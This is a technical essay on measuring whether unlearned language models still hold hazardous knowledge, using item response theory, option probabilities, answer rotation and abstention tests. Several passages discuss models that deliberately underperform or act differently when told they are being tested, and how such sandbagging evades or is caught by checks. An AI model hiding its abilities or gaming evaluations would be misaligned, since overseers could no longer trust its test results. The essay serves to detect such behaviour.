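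Curves fitted on ordinary language models have a different weakness. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores often mainly reflect model size. An ordinary model that does badly on WMDP is therefore likely to be small and weak at everything, whereas a successfully unlearned model should be weak in only one subject.

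### Looking for unnatural answers after unlearning

No published study appears to have fitted the 3PL to unlearned models or used IRT to look for unnatural patterns in their answers. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, came closest with a related technique called cognitive diagnosis, which estimates how well a student has mastered each part of a subject. In place of students, they tested two base models, versions of each unlearned with eight different methods, and checkpoints saved during unlearning. The questions covered 13 areas of knowledge about cyberattacks. One unlearned Llama model scored only 16.8% overall but still seemed proficient in one of these areas.

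But their method has no guessing parameter. After NPO, the Llama model answered 29.75% of the four-option questions correctly, which means it knew 6% of the answers according to the know-or-guess formula. Two versions of the diagnosis put its average mastery at 40% and 50%. Mastery isn't the same as the share of answers known, but such high values for a model near chance suggest that the method counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

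To use the 3PL, a developer could first fit the questions' parameters to many ordinary models' answers on a test that covers both hazardous and harmless subjects. The developer could then hold those parameters fixed and estimate the unlearned model's ability in each subject separately. Land and Bikel did something similar to find models that were unusually good or bad at one kind of question. Unlearning should lower the model's ability in the hazardous subject and leave its ability in the others unchanged. The developer could also use a person-fit statistic to check whether the model answers like an ordinary respondent of its new ability.

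The best-known one is l_z. Let x be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let P be the probability of a correct answer at the respondent's estimated ability. The log-likelihood of all the answers is:

ℓ = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

The statistic l_z is ℓ minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of ℓ. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern of answers is very unlikely at that ability.

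Suppose a model takes a test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions about musical instruments, and a respondent of its ability has an 80% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one. The model should get about 40 easy and 15 hard questions right, a total of 55, which would give an l_z of zero. A model that gets 25 easy and 30 hard questions right has the same total, but its l_z is −7.0. It correctly answers obscure questions about Baroque bows but not how many strings a violin has, as might happen if unlearning had targeted the best-known facts.

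Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well l_z detects models that change their behaviour during an evaluation. They told models in the prompt that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than usual. l_z flagged 90% of the altered runs when this instruction applied to only one category of questions, 97% when it applied only to questions with a trigger phrase, and 35% when it applied to every question. The last rate was lower because a model that is more cautious throughout looks like an ordinary cautious model. The threshold also flagged 10% of unaltered models. Comparing a model's current ability with its earlier record caught 84% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every question.

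These were prompted models, and unlearning makes more lasting changes. But the same difficulty would arise if unlearning made a model uniformly worse at the hazardous subject. Comparing it with the base model would show the drop in ability but not the cause. Analysing all the subjects together would make the unlearned model stand out, but so would a model that had never been trained on the hazardous subject. The developer should therefore compute l_z within that subject and ideally compare the result with the values for reference models.

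Near the floor, l_z can also measure person fit only if the questions have different guessing parameters. If the parameters are all the same, a very weak respondent has the same chance of answering each question correctly, so ℓ depends only on the number of correct answers and can't show whether the pattern of answers is unusual.

A developer might therefore want to keep giveaway questions in the test. EleutherAI's strongly filtered model scored 49% on the giveaway questions and 35% on the rest. A model of similar size that had lost the knowledge but kept its general skill should show roughly the same gap. A model that always picks the same letter, or can no longer read the question, would score about 25% on both groups if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. However, a model that suppresses its knowledge and then guesses skilfully would give the same answers as one that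 had lost it, so a developer could not use person fit to distinguish them.

### Comparing groups of models

Differential item functioning (DIF) compares how two groups answer a single question, whereas person fit examines one respondent's whole set of answers. A question shows DIF if respondents of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Traxler and colleagues used DIF to look for questions in the physics test that were unfair to women or men, and found six that were substantially unfair to women and two that favoured them. Removing all the questions that were significantly unfair to either group halved the gap between men's and women's scores in their main sample.

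A common measure is the Mantel–Haenszel statistic, which compares the odds of a correct answer among respondents at the same total-score level. Multiplying the logarithm of the combined odds ratio by −2.35 converts it to a scale from the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Values between −1 and 1 count as negligible, and values of at least 1.5 in either direction count as large.

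An evaluator could compare ordinary models with unlearned models that have similar scores on the hazardous test. Suppose 60% of the ordinary models answer a question about violins correctly, but only 30% of the unlearned ones do. The odds of a correct answer are 1.5 and 0.43, so the odds ratio is 3.5 and the value on the scale is −2.9, which is a large difference. If most questions containing the word "violin" show such a difference, but questions about "the smallest instrument in a string quartet" don't, unlearning has probably made the models react to the word without removing the facts. Reference models would be an even better comparison group, because any large difference from them would show that the unlearned models don't answer as genuinely ignorant models do.

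The matching depends on which questions serve as anchors. Dhar and colleagues looked for questions that become unusually hard or easy in translation. They first chose a set of stable anchor questions to put the languages on a common scale. In an unlearning study, the anchors could be hazardous questions that the method affects in the typical way. If the anchors came from harmless subjects, nearly every hazardous question would show a large difference, which would only confirm that the model had got worse at the hazardous subject.

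The main obstacle is having too few models. Even with 50 models in each group, the value of −2.9 has a standard error of about 1. With eight in each group, the standard error is about 2.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Checkpoints from the same training run would add little, because their answers are so similar. It would be more practical to test together all the questions that share a feature, such as naming the instrument.

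A tester could also get more information from each model by using the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits a two-parameter model to probabilities as well as to right and wrong answers, but tests the method only on simulated data and leaves out the guessing parameter.

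## What the probabilities of the options reveal

Forced-choice scoring records only the most likely letter, but the probabilities of all four options can reveal partial knowledge without asking the model to report anything. These probabilities exist even when a model would refuse to answer, so Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used them in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* to find which option models prefer in moral dilemmas.

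### Log score, rank and margin

In the first violin example, the unlearned model gave a probability of 0.0003 to A (three strings) and 0.0002 to B (four strings, the key). Suppose C and D got 0.00005 each. Rescaled to add up to 1, the four probabilities are 50%, 33%, 8% and 8%. Forced choice records A and marks the question wrong, but three other measures show that the model leans towards the key:

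- The log score is the natural logarithm of the key's rescaled probability, here ln 0.33 = −1.10. This is the logarithmic scoring rule again. A model with no preference gets ln 0.25 = −1.39.
- The rank is the key's place when the options are in order of probability. Here it is 2, and blind guessing gives an average of 2.5.
- The margin is the key's log-probability minus that of the best distractor, here ln(0.0002/0.0003) = −0.41. It is positive whenever forced choice marks the answer correct.

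A model that doesn't know the answers should have a negative margin on average, because the margin compares the correct answer with the most probable of three distractors. If the model's four log-probabilities differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average margin is −0.85. Rescaling also hides how little probability the letters received in total (0.06% in this example), so testers should publish that figure too.

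### Knowledge hidden behind a favourite letter

A strong preference for one letter can keep a model's knowledge from showing in its accuracy at all. Suppose an unlearned model adds two units of log-odds to option A on every question and half a unit to the correct answer. Each unit multiplies an option's odds against the others by about 2.7. The model always answers A because that option gets the larger boost, and it scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

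The tester can cancel the preference by asking each question four times and shifting the options one place each time, so that each option appears once at each letter. The table gives the log-probabilities for the violin question.

| Option at A | Three | Four (key) | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −0.40 | −1.90 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| Four | −2.72 | −0.22 | −2.72 | −2.72 |
| Five | −2.40 | −1.90 | −0.40 | −2.40 |
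| Six | −2.40 | −1.90 | −2.40 | −0.40 |
| Total | −7.92 | −5.92 | −7.92 | −7.92 |

The correct option has the highest total. Each option gets the two-unit bonus once, when it is at A, so the bonus doesn't affect the comparison. The correct option also gets its half unit in all four orders, which puts it two units ahead of the others. The same happens on every question, so a model that scored 25% has information about all the answers. A simple vote over the four orders would have missed this, because each option gets one vote.

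The next table compares this model with one that has the same letter preference but no knowledge. The tester gets the combined results by averaging each option's log-probability over the four orders and rescaling.

| Measure | Letter preference only | Letter preference and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one order | 25% | 25% |
| Average rank of the key, one order | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Average log score, one order | −1.84 | −1.48 |
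| Average margin, one order | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy, four orders combined | 25% | 100% |
| Log score, four orders combined | −1.39 | −1.04 |
| Margin, four orders combined | 0 | 0.5 |

With only one order of the options, the log score is misleading. The model with knowledge gets −1.48, worse than the −1.39 of a model with no preferences, because its score falls sharply whenever the key is not at A. The average rank does reveal the knowledge, but only because this model leans towards the key on every question and the keys are balanced. Combining the four orders makes all the measures easier to interpret.

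### Letter preference in real models

Many models prefer some answer positions over others. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each position in turn and found that some models avoid D. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, put MMLU's correct answers in the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Newer models can have strong preferences too, especially when they have little other information. Ovcharov gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the options from 400 Ukrainian law questions without the questions. It chose correctly 12% of the time when the correct answer was at A and 65% of the time when it was at D.

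In the largest of these comparisons, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks under every rotation of the options. On questions with at least three options, accuracy was an average of 16.7 percentage points higher with the correct answer at the best letter than at the worst. One of their examples asks which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Phi-3-mini chose A in all four orders, so it was right only when heat was at A. In the other three orders, heat still got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and whichever option was at A got almost all the rest. The wrong options had almost no support except at A, so adding up each option's log-probabilities across the four orders would easily pick heat.

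Ok and colleagues also separate how often a model's answers change from which letters the changing answers go to. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. If the model chooses the same option in every rotation, the question adds one answer to each letter's total, so only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. Measured as a standard deviation, the unevenness across all answers equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the flipping questions.

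The flip rate helps show whether an unlearned model that scores 25% is guessing blindly. A model that always answers A flips on every question, and one that picks at random flips on 98%. A model that knows a quarter of the answers and is misinformed about the rest never flips, because it picks the same option wherever it appears. A low flip rate at chance accuracy therefore rules out blind guessing, though the stable answers could also come from harmless preferences, such as one for longer options.

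Some methods take less computation than running every rotation, but they only partly remove the effect of letter preference. Estimating a model's preference from 5% of the questions and dividing it out reduced the 16.7-point range to 9.6 points. Combining each order with its reverse reduced it to 8.2. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cannot cancel a preference for both outer letters. Reversal also raised the share of questions that models got wrong in every order by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy, so more consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

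### What rotation recovers from a damaged model

Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, report a real case similar to the always-A example, although they damaged their models by rounding the weights to save memory, not by unlearning. They tested the rounded Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 1,200 questions from four ordinary benchmarks. They combined the option orders by averaging probabilities instead of log-probabilities.

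| Version of the model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders combined | Probability on the four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits per weight) | 49.4% | 54.8% | 79% |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% | 57% |
| Rounded to 3 bits | 25.4% | 26.0% | 35% |

After correction for chance, the 4-bit model's estimated knowledge is 13% of the answers with the options in one order and 30% with the orders combined. Testing one order therefore missed more than half of its measurable knowledge, mostly because the model chose the same letter for about 78% of its answers. On a question about what would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose A in all four orders, whichever option was listed there. Averaged over the orders, it assigned a probability of 38% to flashlights and extra batteries and 24% to the next most probable option. Khan and colleagues picked this question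 using a rule that selects such cases, so the totals in the table are better evidence.

The 3-bit model also had a strong letter preference, but rotation recovered almost nothing. A developer who saw only the one-order scores might call both models damaged and would not know that one still had most of its knowledge. However, the 3-bit result shows only that the knowledge no longer affects the letter probabilities. The model might still have some of it in a form that this test cannot detect.

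Rotation helps little when letter preference is not the main problem. *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026) tested a small model built for choosing among options. The model changed its answer on 25.8% of questions when the options moved, yet voting over the orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%. Rotation also doesn't remove the clues in giveaway questions, because a suspiciously long option is equally long in every position. Sonnet averaged 36% over the four positions without seeing the law questions. A combined score therefore still needs a measured floor, ideally from running a reference model on the same test with the same rotations.

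### Scores far below 25%

A score far below 25% is evidence of knowledge, because a model needs some information about the keys to avoid them consistently.

Psychologists use this reasoning to detect feigned memory loss. They show someone a series of pictures, then present pairs and ask which picture in each pair was in the series. A person with no memory of the pictures should get about half right. Someone who gets only 15 of 50 right has probably recognised many of the pictures and chosen the wrong ones on purpose, because guessing gives a score that low only about once in 300 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the idea to models that may be hiding their abilities.

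On the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level rejects blind guessing if the model gets 287 or fewer right, which is a score below about 22.6%. This is the lower end of the interval calculated earlier for a score of 25%. On the 408 chemistry questions, the limit is 84 correct answers, or 20.6%.

This test is not very sensitive. If a model recognises the key on a share r of the questions, always avoids it there and guesses on the rest, its expected score is (1 − r)/4. It has to avoid the key on about 10% of the biology questions before its expected score falls to 22.6%. A model that gives the answers it knows becomes detectable at about 3%, because each known answer raises the expected score by three times as much as an avoided key lowers it. One known answer likewise cancels three cases of misinformation.

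A model may also hide its knowledge without avoiding the correct answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions, this brings the score towards 25%, so the binomial test would miss the underperformance. Rotating the options is the better check in this case, provided the model still leans slightly towards the correct answer.

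### Other reasons for a low score

The binomial test assumes that a model without the knowledge has exactly a 25% chance on each question. A significant result shows that this assumption is wrong, but it can be wrong for reasons other than deliberate or trained avoidance.

One is misinformation. If many distractors are as tempting as "cat" in the catgut question, even a reference model would score below 25%.

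An unbalanced answer key can also lower a score. A model that always answers A scores 15% if only 15% of the keys are at A. In their method, Jeong and colleagues deliberately place the keys more often at the letters a model rarely chooses. Letter preference alone then cannot lift a score above chance, but it can push one well below. A model that knows nothing and picks A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% would score only 13%. Their method can therefore show that a high-scoring model has knowledge, but it is unsuitable for interpreting a low score.

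Rotating the options removes the effect of keys being unevenly spread across the letters. The tester can then distinguish misinformation from avoidance by checking how the key ranks in probability among the options. The table shows three models with no bias toward any letter. On a fifth of the questions, the second model gives a particular distractor the highest probability and the other options equal probabilities. The third gives the key the lowest probability on a fifth of the questions.

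| Rank of the key | Blind guessing | Misinformed on a fifth | Avoids the key on a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 27% | 40% |

The last two models have the same accuracy, but only the third model's probabilities help identify the correct answers. Someone who always chose its least likely option would be right 40% of the time. With simple misinformation, the least likely option can be correct at most a third of the time.

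### A method that aims for the middle ranks

Some unlearning research treats any fall in the answer's rank as progress. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), for example, treats a lower rank for the answer's first token as a sign that the model cannot recall the fact. This is reasonable when the token is ranked among many thousands, but when there are only four options, consistently ranking the correct one last identifies it as surely as consistently ranking it first.

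In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) require that, under forced choice, the correct answer rank neither consistently first nor consistently last in probability, because a correct answer in last place "merely encodes reversible anti-knowledge". Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), works on multimodal models, which take both images and text. It lowers the probability of the words that contain the forgotten answer, and trains the model to say that it doesn't know by imitating a frozen copy of itself that is instructed to profess ignorance. The training also includes a part that preserves other knowledge.

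The tests of FASD used questions about invented people, each with a portrait and a biography. The models were trained on these profiles before unlearning. In the main results, accuracy on the forgotten people was 1.67% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.00% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Accuracy this far below chance might seem to show that the models had learned to avoid the correct options.

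The models were free to refuse, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. The larger model replied exactly "I don't know" to 84 of the 120 questions. It got six of the other 36 right, or 17%, which is compatible with guessing. Chen and colleagues then told this model to output only a letter and compared the probabilities of the letters. They did the same with two versions of the base model that had not undergone unlearning. They instructed one to refuse and pushed the other's activations towards refusal.

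| Eight-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, refusals allowed | Exact refusals | Forced-choice accuracy | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.7% | 0% | 64.2% | 1.3 |
| Told to refuse | 0% | 100% | 43.3% | −0.2 |
| Pushed towards refusal | 0% | 92.5% | 45.8% | 0.2 |
| After FASD | 5.0% | 70% | 15.8% | −3.7 |

When forced to choose an option, the two models that refuse to answer still pick the correct one far more often than chance. The FASD model gets 19 of 120 right, and random guessing would produce a score that low only about 1% of the time.

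The ranks are evidence against avoidance. The correct answer ranked first 19 times, second 36 times, third 36 times and last 29 times. If the model had got only 19 right because it ranked answers it knew last, the correct answer would have come last about 63 times. The observed ranks are much closer to those of a model that favours certain wrong options or letters. Chen and colleagues calculate that discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the other three would give 28% accuracy, hardly better than chance.

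Letter position explains most of the low score. Rotating the options raised average accuracy to 27.7%, whereas a settled preference for particular wrong answers would have kept it low. The result meets the paper's requirement, but it is weaker evidence of removal than it looks. With only 120 questions, the estimate of 30% accuracy after subtracting letter preference is compatible with the model knowing up to about 18% of the answers. If the original order was one of the four rotations, the model scored about 32% on the other three, which hints that some knowledge survives when the layout is unfamiliar.

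Two other results support the same conclusion. On a separate set with reworded questions and altered images of the same people, the larger model still scored 40%, compared with 61% before unlearning. When only the wording of the original questions changed, its accuracy stayed at about 4%, so the altered images may have brought the answers back. When Chen and colleagues left out the training in professing ignorance, forced-choice accuracy was 58%, only six points below the base model, so the part of the method meant to remove the knowledge had little effect by itself on which letter the model chose.

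The average margin of −3.7 is also far from indifference, since the model typically gave some distractor about 40 times the probability of the key. Even averaged over the four rotations, the margin was −2.1. A model that was never trained on information about these people might also strongly favor some options arbitrarily, so the fair comparison would be with such a model's margins.

*Compared to What?* (2026) shows why this comparison matters by testing models built to have a known state, including some with suppressed knowledge and one that had never learned the facts. Their accuracy on the forgotten questions barely distinguished the two kinds. Only over-suppression, which means pushing the probability of the forgotten answers down too far, flagged every model treated with a real unlearning method.

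### Miscalibrated and deliberately even probabilities

The size of a probability is less trustworthy than its rank. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found that the answer probabilities of Qwen3.5-27B differed from its accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points. Dividing the model's log-odds by 1.6 reduced the gap to six points. This changes every log score and margin but not the ranks. In the always-A example, halving all the log-odds would lower the key's combined probability from 35% to 30%, but the key would still rank first. A tester who compares a base model with its unlearned version by log score should therefore check whether unlearning has flattened the probabilities on harmless questions too.

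Unlearning may distort the probabilities in less regular ways, and a developer can also train a model directly to make them even. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a method that maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the text to be forgotten, making them as even as possible. If this also evens out the probabilities of the answer letters, the log score will approach −1.39 and the correct answer's average rank will approach 2.5, whether or not the model still contains the facts.

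An older experiment with image classifiers shows how little of a model such training may need to change. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) used a test that predicts from a model's confidence which images were in its training data. Retraining only the final layer to give better-calibrated confidence lowered the test's score from 0.91 to 0.02, although the researchers had not tried to remove anything.

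## When the model declines to answer

An unlearned model may also abstain, either by refusing or by saying that it doesn't know. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but be too unsure or unwilling to answer, and most tests can't distinguish these cases. Forced-choice tests record a letter even when the model would have abstained, and tests that accept free replies usually count an abstention as wrong. Counting abstentions as wrong lowers the score, which makes unlearning look more successful on a hazard test, where developers hope for a low one. The larger model unlearned with FASD scored 5% mainly because it declined to answer most of the questions.

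### When it pays to guess

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A respondent who gives an option a probability p of being correct has an expected score of p for choosing it and zero for leaving the question blank. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, however unsure the respondent is.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to 1, and a blank still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then:

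p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises a respondent's expected score only when its confidence is above t. With t = 0.25, the penalty is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, the classical penalty for four-option questions, and the right-hand side becomes the formula for the chance-corrected score. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The table gives the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence.

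| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1/3 (t = 0.25) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no idea) | 0.25 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 33% (one distractor ruled out) | 0.33 | 0.11 | −1.67 |
| 50% (two distractors ruled out) | 0.50 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Under the classical penalty, anyone who can rule out a single distractor should answer, so a blank suggests ignorance. Under a penalty of 3, someone hesitating between two options and someone with no idea should both leave the question blank. A heavier penalty discourages more errors but makes a blank weaker evidence of ignorance.

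### What people leave blank

People don't follow this arithmetic closely. Early tests with a penalty told examinees not to guess. As Frary recounts, the psychologist Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that examinees who ignored the instruction would probably outscore equally able ones who obeyed it. Most later instructions encouraged examinees to guess whenever they could rule out an option.

Many test-takers still leave too many questions blank. Frary reports that in several studies, people who went back to questions they had skipped answered them correctly more often than chance would predict. Some people skip questions because they wrongly believe that random guessing will lower their score, and others because they are timid. In a 1977 experiment by Frary and Cross, how much people gained by answering the skipped questions was related to their personality. However, Angoff and Schrader concluded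 from large samples in 1984 that people did no better than chance on such questions. Albanese reanalysed their data two years later and found above-chance success in one phase of the study.

A score that penalises wrong answers partly measures willingness to guess. In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel show that under the classical penalty, anyone who wants the highest expected score does at least as well by answering as by leaving a blank. But people may have other goals or misjudge their own uncertainty, and it is very hard to write instructions that suit them all. Budescu and Bar-Hillel therefore recommend counting only correct answers, which gives everyone a reason to answer every question. Forced choice, which makes a model pick one of the options, also ensures that every question is answered.

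### Why models tend to guess

Models may have learned to guess from the way developers grade them. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the researcher Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. In the accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that grading only on accuracy encourages such answers. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives at most partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

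*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong but still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

One proposed remedy is to tell the model in each question how many points an error loses or an abstention earns. (For a required confidence t of 0.75, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The researchers who proposed this tested it on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

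Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple check that makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers doesn't always make a model abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that none of 11 models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions under any of the penalties, although they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. Several models did abstain on harder science questions. GPT-4o declined 21% of them when the penalty for an error was 100 points, which means answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%.

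Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates assistants that search a collection of documents before replying. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the assistant is more than 80% likely to be right. The evaluators don't tell the assistants about the penalty because they want to measure how readily each product abstains as shipped.

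If training rewards guessing, a model that has lost its hazardous knowledge may well keep guessing, so answering every question doesn't show that a model still knows the answers. Penalising wrong answers doesn't show whether a model that declines every question knows them, because it scores zero either way.

### Requiring an answer afterwards

To find out whether a model knows the answers it declines to give, a tester can ask every question twice:

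1. In the first round, the model may abstain. The tester records every abstention, and whether each answer was correct.
2. In the second round, the tester uses forced choice on the same questions. Each question starts a new conversation, so that an earlier refusal can't influence the answer.
3. The tester scores the forced answers separately for the questions on which the model had abstained.

Suppose two models take the thousand-question test on musical instruments. Each declines 800 questions and gets 50 of the other 200 right, so both score 5% if declined questions count as wrong. The tester then requires answers to the 800 declined questions. One model gets 200 right, which is exactly chance. The other gets 560 right, or 70%, which corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers and guessing the rest, so it had declined many questions it could answer.

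Scoring the declined questions separately also helps when abstentions are rare. If a model declines only 100 questions, gets 60 of them right when forced to answer, and guesses blindly on the other 900, its overall forced-choice score is about 28.5%. A tester might attribute that score to a few giveaway questions, even though a blind guesser would almost never get 60 of the 100 declined questions right.

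The questions a model declines may be harder or easier to guess than the rest, so the best floor for its score on them is a reference model's score on the same questions. A score at that floor rules out simple unwillingness to answer, but not deeper suppression or damage.

### Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option

One way to let a model abstain on a multiple-choice test is to add an option for it. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. The original Zephyr-7B chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the version unlearned with RMU and 94.2% for the version unlearned with NPO.

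Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret the 94.2% as a sign of excessive forgetting, which makes the model avoid the other four options, rather than as an admission of ignorance. They determined each choice by comparing the probabilities of the options' full texts, not of their letters. NPO lowers the probability of the biology texts used for unlearning, so the model could choose an option that contains no biology regardless of its meaning. The NPO model was probably not assessing its own knowledge, since its free replies were mostly gibberish and one turned into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance.

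The result also doesn't show that the NPO model was hiding knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that it scored 26% with the usual four options. If that figure comes from the same model and questions, its accuracy with four options on the questions where it chose the fifth must be between 21% and 28%, because those questions make up nearly the whole test. In that case, requiring an answer would have revealed little or no knowledge.

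For RMU, the same reasoning gives only a wide range. In earlier tests, Zephyr-7B with RMU applied scored about 30% on questions with four options. If the model chose "I don't know" on 62.5% of the questions, its forced-choice accuracy on those could be anywhere from 0% to 48%. A tester would have to score those questions separately to find the actual figure.

Gu and colleagues devised a test of whether a model chooses the fifth option for its meaning. They placed "I don't know" at E, then replaced it with "I like the weather in California". A model that uses the option to express ignorance should stop choosing it after the change. They ran the test on a model with eight billion parameters, which the paper calls Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another. Before unlearning, the model chose "I don't know" on 12.1% of the questions and the weather sentence on 2.4%. After unlearning with NPO,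 the rates were 71.0% and 71.1%, so the model evidently favoured position E regardless of the text there.

Gu and colleagues then moved the extra option randomly among the five positions, so that a model picking at random would choose it 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the weather sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 3.7% | 6.2 points |
| After RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% | 2.8 points |
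| After training to say "I don't know" | 22.4% | 19.6% | 2.8 points |
| After NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% | 1.6 points |

The difference is a better measure of real abstention than the first column alone. Only the base model clearly distinguishes the two sentences. The other three differences could be due to chance, assuming each percentage is based on all 1,273 questions and the errors are independent. Even the model trained to say "I don't know" shows little sign of choosing the option for its meaning.

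Letter preference can't directly explain the 94.2% in *Leak@k*, because Reisizadeh and colleagues compared texts instead of letters. But an irrelevant sentence, such as one about California weather, would be a useful control there too. If the NPO model chose that sentence just as often, it would be avoiding biology rather than reporting ignorance.

NPO also damages models' general abilities, which makes their multiple-choice answers even harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues found that after NPO, Zephyr answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591, and its success at following instructions fell from 99% to zero. Its MMLU score fell much less, from 58.5% to 43.7%.

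### Whether refusals last

The same study, published in May 2026, also tested refusals in open conversation. Gu and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods, using about 1,200 of the WMDP biology questions without the answer options. When a model refused or said it didn't know, they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. The table gives the percentage of all questions that each version of Zephyr declined at first and the percentage it still declined after the follow-up. BLUR, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. ReVa, which Gu and colleagues developed, pushes those activations towards the ones the model produces when it says it doesn't know.

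| Model | Declined at first | Still declined after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

The base model and the RMU model almost never decline, although the base model scores far higher on the usual test. The difference between their refusal rates is too small to be meaningful, because the method for detecting refusals makes errors. Gu and colleagues searched for typical phrases, and when they checked the results against another model's labels, the search had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not refusals.

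A model can refuse more often while losing hardly any knowledge, as in the earlier case of "masked knowledge". Training the eight-billion-parameter model to say "I don't know" raised its refusals from 5.9% to 15.0%, while its forced-choice accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. These figures cover the whole test, so they don't show whether the model knew the answers it refused to give. It may have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong anyway.

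A model can abandon a refusal without revealing hazardous knowledge. The follow-up asked only for a yes or no, and a model that replied "no" counted as having changed its position even though it had revealed nothing. In a longer test, Gu and colleagues rephrased the question over five rounds, and refusals by the RMU model with ReVa fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. The model's forced-choice accuracy was 30.6%, so many of the answers it eventually gave were probably wrong.

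### Abstention as a safeguard

A developer could argue that the reason for an abstention doesn't matter. If a model reliably declines to explain something dangerous, the user gets no help, whether or not the model knows the answer. Abstention can also be useful after the knowledge is gone. When Gu and colleagues asked an RMU model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the model invented a description of the drug. "I don't know" would have been safer for someone seeking medical information.

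This argument is strongest when people can use the model only through the developer's own service, because the developer can then watch for repeated attempts, add other filters and withdraw a model that starts to give answers. Even then, the model has to keep abstaining when users reword a question or keep asking. The BLUR model with ReVa still abstained after one follow-up question, which is encouraging but a mild test. Abstention that falls from 64% to 25% over five rounds of ordinary questions is not reliable, and a user who draws many replies to the same question has more chances to get an answer.

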